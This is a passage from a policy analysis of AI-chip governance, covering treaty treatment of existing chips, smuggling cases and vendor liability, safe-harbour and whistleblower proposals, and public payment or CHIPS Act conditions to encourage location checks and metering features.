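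An approved-hardware rule for new purchases would not cover existing chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year, those chips' share of the total would fall to half after one year and an eighth after three. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink when others are added. They are right where a treaty limits training, because 200,000 H100s, or one percent of 20.2 million chips, could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two months. The old chips matter much less to a regulator who mainly wants vendors to build a feature.

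Replacing existing chips early would cost a site with 10,000 of them $250m at the example's price of $25,000 each, compared with $80,000 a year for inspections. A firmware update might be enough for chips that already have keys, such as the H100, but an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring could decline to install it. Exempting old chips completely would raise their resale value to buyers who want to avoid monitoring.

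The draft treaty deals with existing chips by concentrating them in monitored sites:

- Governments must find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, register it and bring it into a declared site within 120 days, then update the register at least every 90 days.
- Owners keep their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, while the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.
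- Any transfer of chips needs 14 days' notice and approval, and even broken chips count until inspectors certify their destruction.

Scher and colleagues also discuss doing this in stages, starting with sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and moving to those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a government longer to hide its smaller clusters.

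Monitoring data centres reduces a chipmaker's incentive to build governance features, because cameras and guards serve some of the same purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Scher and colleagues expect secure chip features to take two to five years, after which chips might not need to be in declared sites. A treaty could reward these features by letting owners keep chips that have them wherever they liked. Customers who disliked monitored sites would then press Nvidia and AMD to build them.

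### Splitting sites and moving abroad

With a threshold of 10,000 chips, an operator with 12,000 could stay under it by putting 6,000 in each of two buildings. An honest operator would gain little from this, since a second building costs far more than an audit. But an operator that wanted to hide a training run would find it worthwhile, particularly as developers get better at training models over slow connections.

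The usual way to stop owners from escaping a rule by splitting up their chips is to count linked sites together, as BIS's November rule does. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same task. It also limits a cluster's total memory, which makes it harder to train one model across many small groups, and bans owners from breaking up clusters to escape the rule. A regulator could add up all the chips a company controls, but a determined evader would use several companies, so the regulator would also need vendors' sales records.

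Operators could also avoid a domestic hardware rule by building in another country. The November rule exempts companies with an American parent from licensing in Malaysia, so an American cloud company could expand there. BIS could prevent this by asking for the same evidence in the monthly report that exempt companies must file. Few companies would relocate a data centre to avoid attestation, which costs them almost nothing, but some might do so to avoid reporting their workloads.

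### A few very large buyers

According to Epoch AI's figures, a rule that applied only to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would cover 71% of the world's AI computing power. A vendor whose chips lacked a required feature could lose a major customer. These companies already keep inventories and have security teams, so they could comply more easily than a start-up.

The five large operators are also big enough to resist. They can lobby together, and a government that wants them to build quickly may not want to argue with all five. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which the regulator would have to test independently. A high threshold would spare small operators, but those include some of the neoclouds that worry export officials most.

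### What operator rules could obtain beyond location

Location reporting is the least useful chip feature for a domestic regulator to require, because the regulator already has the address of every registered site. Attestation is much more useful, since it lets an inspector count genuine chips without opening every server, and Nvidia's recent chips support it. A rule requiring data centre operators to use attestation could get this started within a year or two.

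Requirements on large data centres are most useful for metering and workload reporting, which are hard to obtain through export licences. The regulator has authority over the company that runs the chips, and can compare a meter's readings with that company's electricity and billing records. It could start with the operator's own records and require tamper-resistant meters in chips sold after, say, 2030. Vendors would have time to design the circuitry and could count on sales to every large site, provided they believed the rule would last that long. They would struggle to believe this if the rule rested on an executive order, as the Biden reporting requirement did, so the date would need to be in a statute.

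## Penalties for diverted chips and safe harbours

Congress and BIS could also impose financial penalties on vendors whose chips are smuggled, and exempt vendors that had taken specified precautions. This would raise F, the expected penalties that a vendor avoids by building a feature, in the inequality from "What a chipmaker gains and loses by building a feature". F is small today because the company that designed a smuggled chip is seldom liable.

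### When a chipmaker is liable

BIS can fine a company that ships a controlled chip without the licence it needed, even if the company made an honest mistake. But most smuggled chips leave the vendor legally, and someone else breaks the law later. The vendor is then liable only if it caused the violation or went ahead with a transaction despite knowing about the violation.

BIS's rules define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, which officials can infer from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which might have made it easier to fine a careless vendor, but the current definition keeps the older wording.

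In May 2025 BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed 11 red flags for sellers of AI chips. They include:

- a customer that first bought such chips after October 2022, when the controls began
- a home address on an order too large for one person
- a company with little or no presence online, or with an address close to that of a blacklisted company
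- a customer that won't say where its parent company has its headquarters
- a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers
- a cloud company that can't confirm its users aren't headquartered in China.

The guidance recommends site visits or independent audits and warns sellers not to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. A single red flag doesn't prove knowledge, but a company that ignores several gives prosecutors much of the evidence they need.

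Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip design tools, paid $140m in July 2025 for continuing to sell to an alias of a Chinese military university after BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2015. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025), sales staff wrote to the customer at university email addresses, technicians installed hardware on university sites, and finance staff noticed that the customer had no internet presence. Nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person export compliance team knew any of this, but BIS added together what the different employees knew.

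Cadence dealt directly with its customer, but chip designers often don't. Nvidia might sell a GPU to a server maker, which sells the finished server to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells it to a shell company that ships it to China. Any suspicious address or odd emails would be in the distributor's files, not Nvidia's. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed diversion on "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

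A company can be penalised for arranging an illegal delivery even if intermediaries carry it out. The Chinese affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, used a local distributor to get 884 items of factory equipment to a blacklisted chipmaker. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* reports that BIS fined Exyte for "causing" violations that unaffiliated companies carried out. But Exyte's affiliate had chosen the recipient. A chip designer that sells to a server maker usually doesn't choose who receives the servers, so BIS could rarely use this theory against it.

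The maximum penalties look severe. According to BIS's *Penalties*, each criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1m. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is the greater of the two only for sales below about $187,000, or seven chips at the earlier example's price.

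BIS can also ban a company from exporting for 180 days at a time, and the Commerce Secretary can impose a ban of up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. A 180-day ban would cost the vendor in the earlier example about $35bn of margin. BIS could credibly threaten a distributor with a ban, but the threat is much less credible against Nvidia, because a ban would halt data centres that the US government wants its allies to build with American chips.

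### What a fine costs on average

Suppose smugglers divert $1bn of a vendor's sales. The maximum fine is $2bn, and if the vendor has a 5% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $100m.

At a 70% margin, the vendor made $700m on those sales, so they would remain profitable unless its chance of receiving the maximum fine reached 35%. If, during a shortage, the vendor could have sold nine-tenths of the chips to legitimate customers, the diverted sales added only $70m to its margin, which is less than the $100m expected penalty.

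A 5% chance of a penalty may be too high an estimate, because officials have to discover the diversion and then prove that the vendor knew. A 50% chance of discovery and a 10% chance of proof give 5%. For a designer three sales away from the smuggler, the chance of proof might be 1%, which reduces the expected penalty to $10m.

A location check that stopped half of this smuggling would save the vendor $50m, half the expected penalty, but cost it $350m in margin, or $35m in a shortage. So at present penalties, a vendor has a reason to stop smuggling mainly when other customers are waiting.

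### How much smuggling there is, and whom prosecutors have charged

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates are closer than they look because Epoch AI's covers a longer period and measures computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as several units.

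A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1bn worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At $25,000 each, that is 40,000 chips, or an annual rate of 160,000, which is close to the CNAS median. The true number was probably lower because smugglers charge more than list price.

Court cases set a minimum, though the allegations in them still have to be proved. Four of the Justice Department's cases are:

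| Case | Alleged method | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | Front company and false shipping papers | Hundreds of GPUs |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Buyers acting for others, and removed labels | At least $160m exported or attempted |
| Super Micro affiliates, March 2026 | Company in South-East Asia, and dummy servers for the auditors | $2.5bn ordered, at least $510m diverted |
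| California business owner, October 2026 | False paperwork and shipments through third countries | More than $300m |

The details come from Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026), AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) and the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Super Micro itself faces no charges and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

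The three cases with a dollar value allege about $970m of diversion. Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth $8.25bn at the price assumed earlier, so these cases cover roughly an eighth of that. If every server ordered in the Super Micro case went to China, the share would be about a third. According to Cotton's letter, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said he worries that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

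These cases mostly concern resellers, middlemen and a server maker's staff, and no case in the table charges a chip designer. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, is a harder case for a chip designer because it was an official Nvidia partner and a very large customer. Cotton's letter says Megaspeed imported more than $4.6bn of Nvidia hardware. If officials proved that a customer had diverted that much hardware with the vendor's knowledge, the vendor's maximum civil fine would be $9.2bn. Prosecutors have announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

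The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sale list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore police. Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to check the shipments itself, but "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List 17 months later, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports. The listing is a precaution and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing an error and plans to challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

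Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on chips made in Taiwan, because BIS left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS disagrees. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly agrees with BIS, because the foreign direct product rule already covers these chips. The listing's main practical effect is that BIS will now presume it should refuse any licence application.

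The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, but an anonymous source told NPR that the company is not viewed as a target (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Huang says that Nvidia never knowingly diverted chips and that it has found no proof that Megaspeed did.

The case suggests how the knowledge rule affects a vendor with a suspicious direct customer. Once Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was blocking inspections, further sales would have been legally dangerous. Nvidia stopped selling, which protected it without requiring any additions to its chips. A location check would have been of limited use at first because, by Huang's account, data centres often left the servers in their boxes for weeks or months. If honest customers did this too, a deadline for connecting chips would have produced false alarms.

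### What other semiconductor companies have paid

BIS has fined several companies in the chip industry for sales to blacklisted Chinese buyers, though none of the cases below involved diverted AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines through South Korea to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on the theory that final assembly there made them Korean. BIS rejected this and imposed the maximum fine, as Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* explains. Bosch settled over goods and software it sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026).

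| Company | Sales involved | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, January 2026 | $2.85m | $1.5m | 0.5 |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | About $126m | $252m | 2 |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72m | $36m | 0.5 |

At the multiple that Exyte and Bosch paid, the vendor with $1bn of diverted sales would expect to pay $25m instead of $100m.

Fines are rising from a low level. The Commerce Department claims an 18-fold increase over the Biden administration, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) mentions a December 2024 Senate report that criticised BIS for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew a violation was highly probable. The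 Cadence settlement came seven months after the Senate report.

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the financial penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He put criminal and administrative penalties in fiscal 2025 at $192m (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026), about one day's export margin for the vendor in the example. Congressman Keith Self's bill would raise the civil maximum to four times the transaction value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025), which would double the example's expected penalty to $200m.

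### How a safe harbour could work

Current law already allows lighter penalties for companies that report their own violations or cooperate. Exyte reported itself and paid about a quarter of the maximum penalty. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy after it cooperated. This leniency comes after a violation, but a vendor deciding whether to build a governance feature needs to know in advance what protection it would get.

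BIS's January 2025 rule for foundries is a closer model. One way to overcome its presumption that a chip is restricted is for a BIS-approved packaging company to attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The attestation is useful because the packager handles the chip and could lose its approval by lying, although it also depends on the designer for business.

A safe harbour for diversion could borrow this structure:

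1. **BIS says which features qualify.** It could require, for example, that 95% of a vendor's exported chips send a signed reply each month that rules out China. A test of this kind covers whether customers use the feature, so a vendor couldn't qualify with software that nobody installs.
2. **Someone independent certifies the feature.** An accredited laboratory could test the design, as laboratories already do for cryptographic products, and auditors could visit a sample of data centres.
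3. **The vendor loses some of its liability.** BIS would agree not to fine it if a later owner diverted a certified chip. The vendor would still be liable for its own unlicensed shipments and for deliberate violations, and resellers and operators would get no protection.
4. **Certain events end the protection.** The vendor might lose it by hiding an alert, by continuing to supply a customer after an unresolved alert, or by failing to fix a known flaw. The certificate could also expire every two years.

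If someone discovers a new way to fake a chip's reply, the vendor should lose protection only for chips it sold after it had a reasonable time to respond. Otherwise one newly found flaw could expose it to fines on years of sales, and it would have little reason to rely on the safe harbour.

### What the protection is worth

A safe harbour is worth at most as much to a vendor as the liability it removes. For complete protection, that limit is the expected fine, which the table gives for $1bn of diverted sales.

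| Chance of paying the maximum | Maximum of twice the sale | Maximum of four times the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10m | $20m |
| 5% | $100m | $200m |
| 20% | $400m | $800m |

In the earlier example, a location check cost $100m to develop, and customers' distrust reduced exports by 1%, which cost another $700m. Only the bottom-right figure would cover both costs. At a 0.5% chance, the safe harbour would be worth little to the vendor.

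Congress would therefore have to strengthen liability before a safe harbour could do much. Raising the maximum fine would help, but the bigger problem is proving what a designer several sales away from the smuggler knew. Congress could reverse the burden of proof, as the foundry rule does, by presuming that a vendor knew about a diversion unless it had run a certified feature, so that a vendor without one could not use ignorance as a defence.

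Vendors would reasonably object that this punishes them for other people's crimes. They might also stop selling to small buyers in South-East Asia instead of building governance features, which would hurt many honest companies. A smaller fixed charge for each diverted chip, perhaps $10,000, would weaken the incentive to refuse those sales, and BIS would not have to prove what the vendor knew. The charge for 40,000 diverted chips would be $400m.

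### Box-ticking, and the danger of knowing

Cadence had asked its customer for written assurance that there was no prohibited user. A safe harbour that accepted such letters would have protected Cadence from penalties while the sales continued. A weak location check could cause the same problem, because vendors would have a legal reason to keep using a certified method after smugglers had learned to fake its results. The two-year expiry would limit the damage.

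BIS treats wilful avoidance of facts as evidence of knowledge, but a vendor that has never built a location check isn't obviously avoiding them. The vendor would find that harder to argue once it had a check. If Nvidia requires its monitoring software at some foreign cloud companies, a prosecutor could ask why it exempted another one that later diverted its chips. No court seems to have decided such a case.

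A vendor that does build the feature will collect data that could be used to show it knew about a diversion, and a more accurate check creates more legal risk. Suppose 1% of a vendor's 10,000 chips in a country are diverted, and every diverted chip fails the check, as do 5% of the others. The vendor receives about 595 alerts, of which 100 are real, so each alert means a 17% chance of diversion, which is probably not a "high probability". If only 0.5% of the others fail, the chance rises to 67%, and it becomes legally risky for the vendor to keep supplying that customer.

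The Cadence case makes this worse, because BIS counted facts from across the company against it, including email addresses in the customer database. By the same reasoning, alerts on an engineering server could count against a vendor even if its compliance staff never saw them. A cautious lawyer might advise the vendor not to collect the data, or to leave it with customers.

A safe harbour could remove this risk by giving the vendor 30 days to investigate an alert, during which the alert alone would not count as knowledge. The vendor would stay protected if it reported unresolved alerts and stopped supplying the customer. This would fit with the Chip Security Act if the final text makes companies report failed checks. A vendor without a governance feature would get no grace period.

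### Paying whistleblowers

Insiders could make enforcement more likely without any change to the chips. The U.S. *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects as a result. For a fine the size of Bosch's, that would be $3.6m to $10.8m. The Senate has passed the bill, and it was pending in the House in June 2026, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

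The bill would give Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. Foreign citizens could claim rewards, which matters because much of the smuggling runs through South-East Asia. Compliance and audit staff generally couldn't, with some exceptions, such as for those who had told their superiors at least 120 days earlier.

According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, the bill copies the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme for reports of securities fraud, which has helped generate more than $6bn in penalties over a decade. BIS has also missed large violations that outsiders found. According to Lawfare, TSMC did not learn that chips it had made had ended up with Huawei until a research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei processor. By then millions of chips had gone to China.

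The reward depends on the fines the government collects, so an employee of a shell company that vanishes after one shipment would get little. Staff at a server maker, a large distributor or a chipmaker could earn far more. If such rewards doubled the chance that the vendor in the example paid the maximum fine, from 5% to 10%, its expected penalty would rise from $100m to $200m, the same effect as doubling the maximum fine.

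Rewards would also make location checks harder to ignore. A chipmaker's engineer who saw the company keep selling to a customer with thousands of unanswered pings would have evidence worth millions of dollars. Some vendors might respond by restricting access to the data or collecting less of it, which is another reason to pair rewards with protection for companies that report their own alerts.

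## Paying chipmakers for the cost

Besides penalising vendors that leave out a governance feature, a government could pay for the feature, which would raise P, the public payments in the inequality from "What a chipmaker gains and loses by building a feature". Congress took a similar approach in 1994, when it required telephone companies to make their networks capable of wiretaps and authorised $500m to reimburse them for changing older equipment.

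### Who bears the risk

| Form of payment | When the government pays | Who loses money if the feature fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement of documented costs | After the vendor has spent the money and sent in invoices | The government |
| Research grant | Before or during the work | The government or charity that funds it |
| Prize | After someone meets a published target | The competitors |
| Advance purchase commitment | When the vendor delivers chips that meet a specification | The vendor |

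A reimbursement programme covers a chipmaker's documented costs whether the feature is weak or strong, and it gives the chipmaker little reason to keep those costs down. The government can reduce both problems by paying only part of the bill, or by holding some money back until the feature passes a test. The chipmaker still carries some risk, because it spends its own money first and the government may reject its claim or run short of funds.

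Grants suit work that may fail, such as designing an enclosure that destroys a chip's keys when someone drills into it. The results can be open to every vendor, but vendors don't have to use them, and the grant may give them no reason to build the feature.

Prizes suit security testing. A government could offer $1m to the first team that extracts a GPU's signing key and fakes a reply to a location check. If nobody won, that would be only weak evidence that the chip was secure, because skilled attackers might not have tried and a state that had succeeded would keep quiet.

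An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of chips if they meet a specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tamper-resistant meter costs $500m to develop and has an 80% chance of working. The government promises to buy 40,000 chips with a working meter. At the earlier example's price and margin, the order would earn the vendor $700m if the meter worked, or $560m on average. That is more than the development cost, so the vendor would go ahead.

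In a shortage the same promise might be worth nothing to the vendor, which could sell those 40,000 chips to someone else. The government would then have to pay a premium of $625m, or about $15,600 a chip, for the vendor to break even on average. It would pay nothing if the meter failed, but it would have to buy chips that met the specification even if the specification was badly written.

Military orders alone are probably too small to support a special chip. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), developing a consumer chip can cost up to $1bn, while the department mostly buys small quantities of many different components. A purchase commitment would work better for a security block that a vendor could add to a chip it already sells in the millions.

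### Proposals that offer markets instead of money

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) adapts the purchase commitment, which it credits with encouraging the development of new vaccines. Under the proposed "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to foreign markets if they built a specified set of security features. For example, it could promise to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to more countries.

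The promise would cost the government no money. The vendor would lose its investment if the feature failed or a later administration broke the promise. After the diffusion rule, a vendor would be right to give little weight to such a promise for any feature that takes three years to build.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a draft rule that would also avoid public spending. The rule would let a company in one of the riskier countries import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had a security certificate. At $25,000 each, the extra 1,500 chips would earn the vendor about $26m of margin per customer. The vendor would have to prove that its feature worked, perhaps by hiring outside testers. The draft would have amended an exemption in the diffusion rule, which BIS has since withdrawn.

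RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms looked for technical solutions that could exempt chips from export controls, so the reward was again market access. RAND suggested adapting the H100's existing counters and adding logic that would enforce a maximum set by a licence, as Ansari describes. That would need less new hardware than a purpose-built meter but would be easier to cheat.

### Proposals for public research money

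Both CNAS papers also recommend public money for research. The first proposes funding work outside the leading chip companies, on tamper-proof enclosures for example, and a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The second, from December 2024, lists possible funders, including NIST and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), and suggests a "grand challenge" to develop secure features.

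The proposals are more specific about time than about money. CNAS estimates that the work would take 18 months to four years, so leading firms that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip and could check it against agreed rules. They want governments to fund the research directly and to create demand by writing such features into export rules, FedRAMP and the specifications for high-security government purchases.

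Their first projects would be fairly modest and include an open design for the second processor, methods for proving how much computation went into training a model, and seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use. Petrie and colleagues warn that the full system could take several years. A companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set a goal of deployment by 2027, but only an early version now looks possible by then.

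### What funders have committed

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the flexHEG reports. The best-documented philanthropic funding is a $4.1m grant round in 2024 for the same kind of design, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7m, the Future of Life Institute $1m and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4m.

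About $3m was for three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, and most of the rest was for university researchers. None of the money was for a company that sells AI accelerators. The Fund warned that some grants might not go ahead.

Other charities have shown interest. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, announced a Future of Life Institute project to improve on-chip governance. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invites work on operating licences, workload attestation and ways to verify how many chips are working together.

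The vendor in the earlier example earns $4.1m of export margin in about half an hour. A sum like that can pay for prototypes and for attacks to test their security, but not for putting a new design into a commercial chip. The drafts of the Chip Security Act provide no money for chipmakers.

### What happened when the US paid telecom carriers

The closest large precedent is the US "rip and replace" programme. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to reimburse carriers for removing and replacing equipment that posed a security risk. In practice this meant equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

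The dates and sums below come from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) and two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) and *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Congress provides $1.9bn. The FCC later approves cost estimates of $4.98bn. |
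| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow the missing $3.08bn |
| May 2025 | The FCC starts paying out the loan and gives most carriers a year to finish |
| December 2025 | Carriers have finished 13 of 126 projects |
| June 2026 | Carriers have finished 53 projects |
| September 2026 | The FCC announces that it has repaid the loan from an auction of radio spectrum |

The first rip-and-replace appropriation covered only 38% of the approved costs, and carriers waited four years for Congress to deal with the rest. Telecompetitor's *SI Wireless Again Scolds FCC for Lack of Rip-and-Replace Reimbursement* describes the complaints of one carrier in Tennessee and Kentucky. Geoffrey Starks wrote in *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation* that the FCC could not finish the job until Congress had fully funded it.

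Even then, more than half the projects missed the May 2026 deadline, and the FCC gave most of those carriers extensions. In the latest updates, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier, and others blamed labour shortages, weather or permits. By the end of May the FCC had approved $1.49bn of claims, about 30% of the estimated cost. Level 3, a larger carrier whose applications the FCC had at first refused for lack of money, will get only 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027. The FCC's August notice, *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026), required carriers that had not finished to report again in late September.

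The FCC's paperwork was not the main cause of delay. In early 2026 the FCC took about two weeks on average to review a claim, and it classed less than 0.1% of payments as improper. But it had received 57,743 claims and had to compare them with a price list, check invoices and inspect sites. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation must repay everything.

For a chipmaker, the shortfall is the most worrying part of this history. If a vendor spent $100m on a feature, received 38% at first and got the other $62m four years later, the delay would cost it about $20m at a 10% annual discount rate. That loss would matter little to Nvidia, but a start-up could run out of money while it waited. Congress should therefore get cost estimates before it sets the budget, and provide the money before any deadline starts to run.

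The precedent also suggests that paying to replace installed chips is unrealistic. The telecom programme's entire $4.98bn would buy about 199,000 chips at $25,000 each, or 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. Public money would go much further on firmware and on designs for future chips.

The telecom programme had a convenient source of money in the spectrum auction, which brought in $3.572bn in winning bids. Commerce has no such auction. The nearest equivalent is the government's 25% charge on H200 sales to China, but Congress would have to set that revenue aside for this purpose, and the amount is uncertain.

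### What payment leaves out

Full reimbursement would have covered most of the loss for a carrier that replaced its Huawei equipment, because the carrier had no particular reason to expect its customers to leave. But a chipmaker's engineering costs may be much smaller than the sales it loses to distrust (see "What a chipmaker gains and loses by building a feature"), and public payment for the engineering would not make up for those lost sales.

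US government payment could even increase foreign customers' distrust. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. CNAS gives it as an example of a mechanism to avoid. In 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10m to make a flawed random-number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. A foreign customer who remembers these cases may trust a location check less if the US government paid for it.

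The best remedy is probably to pay only for designs that anyone can inspect. Petrie and colleagues would make the whole flexHEG design open source because rival governments would have to trust it. An open design doesn't prove that a customer's chips match it, though, so the customer would also need to be able to take some apart.

### Where the money would do most

Payment matters more to small vendors. A $10m project would cost the vendor in the example 0.01% of its annual exports, but a start-up with $100m of sales a tenth of its revenue. A grant could stop a uniform mandate from driving such start-ups out of foreign markets.

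Funding is especially important for tamper-resistant hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for research into protection against physical attacks by attackers as capable as states. Customers who keep their chips in their own guarded buildings have little reason to pay for that much protection, so vendors have little reason to develop it. Grants could pay for the early research, when failure is likely, and a purchase commitment could then help bring a working design into production.

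Independent security testing may be the best use of a small budget. A vendor has mixed incentives to pay people to find flaws that it must then fix or defend to regulators. CSIS points out that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify how officials would verify a chip's location if someone had compromised the protected area that signs its replies. Outside teams could test how hard that area is to compromise. Ten teams at $1m a year each would cost $10m, more than twice the 2024 grant round but a tenth of the example's engineering cost.

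### Should the public pay Nvidia?

There is little case for paying Nvidia to develop a location check, because it already has working software. If vendors expected payment for each new feature, they would have a reason to delay work until they were paid. The Institute for Progress makes a related argument about the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research consortium. The institute wants the center to tackle problems that no existing company has an incentive to solve, rather than subsidise low-risk industry research.

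The argument for payment is that the public gets most of the benefit from catching smugglers, while the vendor bears the cost. That would be a fair reason to compensate a company seriously harmed by the rule, but a firmware update doesn't seriously harm Nvidia. Many safety rules impose costs on manufacturers without compensating them.

It would be better to pay Nvidia for something it wouldn't otherwise provide. For example, Nvidia may see little profit in adding H100 attestation to its monitoring service because the chip is old. The government could pay for that work under a contract that required a working result. It could also pay Nvidia to publish the firmware of the GPU System Processor, a management processor inside its GPUs. Petrie and colleagues would like that firmware to be open source. Nvidia might refuse, since publishing it could help competitors as well as security researchers.

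A programme for smaller companies could follow the example of the FCC, which gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer. The Commerce Department could limit reimbursement to chip designers with annual sales below, say, $1bn. That would exclude AMD as well as Nvidia, which seems right for firmware, because AMD can afford the cost.

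## Conditions on CHIPS Act awards, tax credits and government shareholdings

Chip companies already receive a lot of public money for reasons unrelated to governance features, most of it from the 2022 CHIPS Act. The US government could make some of this money conditional on building a feature. That would raise P, the public payments in the vendor's calculation, without a new spending programme.

### What the act pays for, and on what terms

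The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39bn for grants and loans to particular factories, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. Companies that build chip plants can also claim a tax credit under Section 48D of the tax code. The credit originally covered 25% of a company's investment, and in 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that comes into use after that year. Companies that owe too little tax to use the credit receive it in cash.

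In late 2024 the Biden administration signed awards of up to $7.9bn for Intel, $6.6bn for TSMC, $6.2bn for the memory maker Micron and $4.7bn for Samsung. The tax credit is often worth more than the grant. Intel recorded $5.4bn of credits in 2025, seven times its grants for the year, and TSMC's Arizona plant could qualify for about $16bn in credits.

Recipients accept conditions in return. When Commerce and Intel loosened Intel's award in August 2025, three of the act's own requirements survived, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August:

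- limits on expanding chip manufacturing in certain foreign countries, chiefly China
- limits on joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities
- limits on what the company does with the money, such as a ban on using it for dividends, share buybacks or plants abroad.

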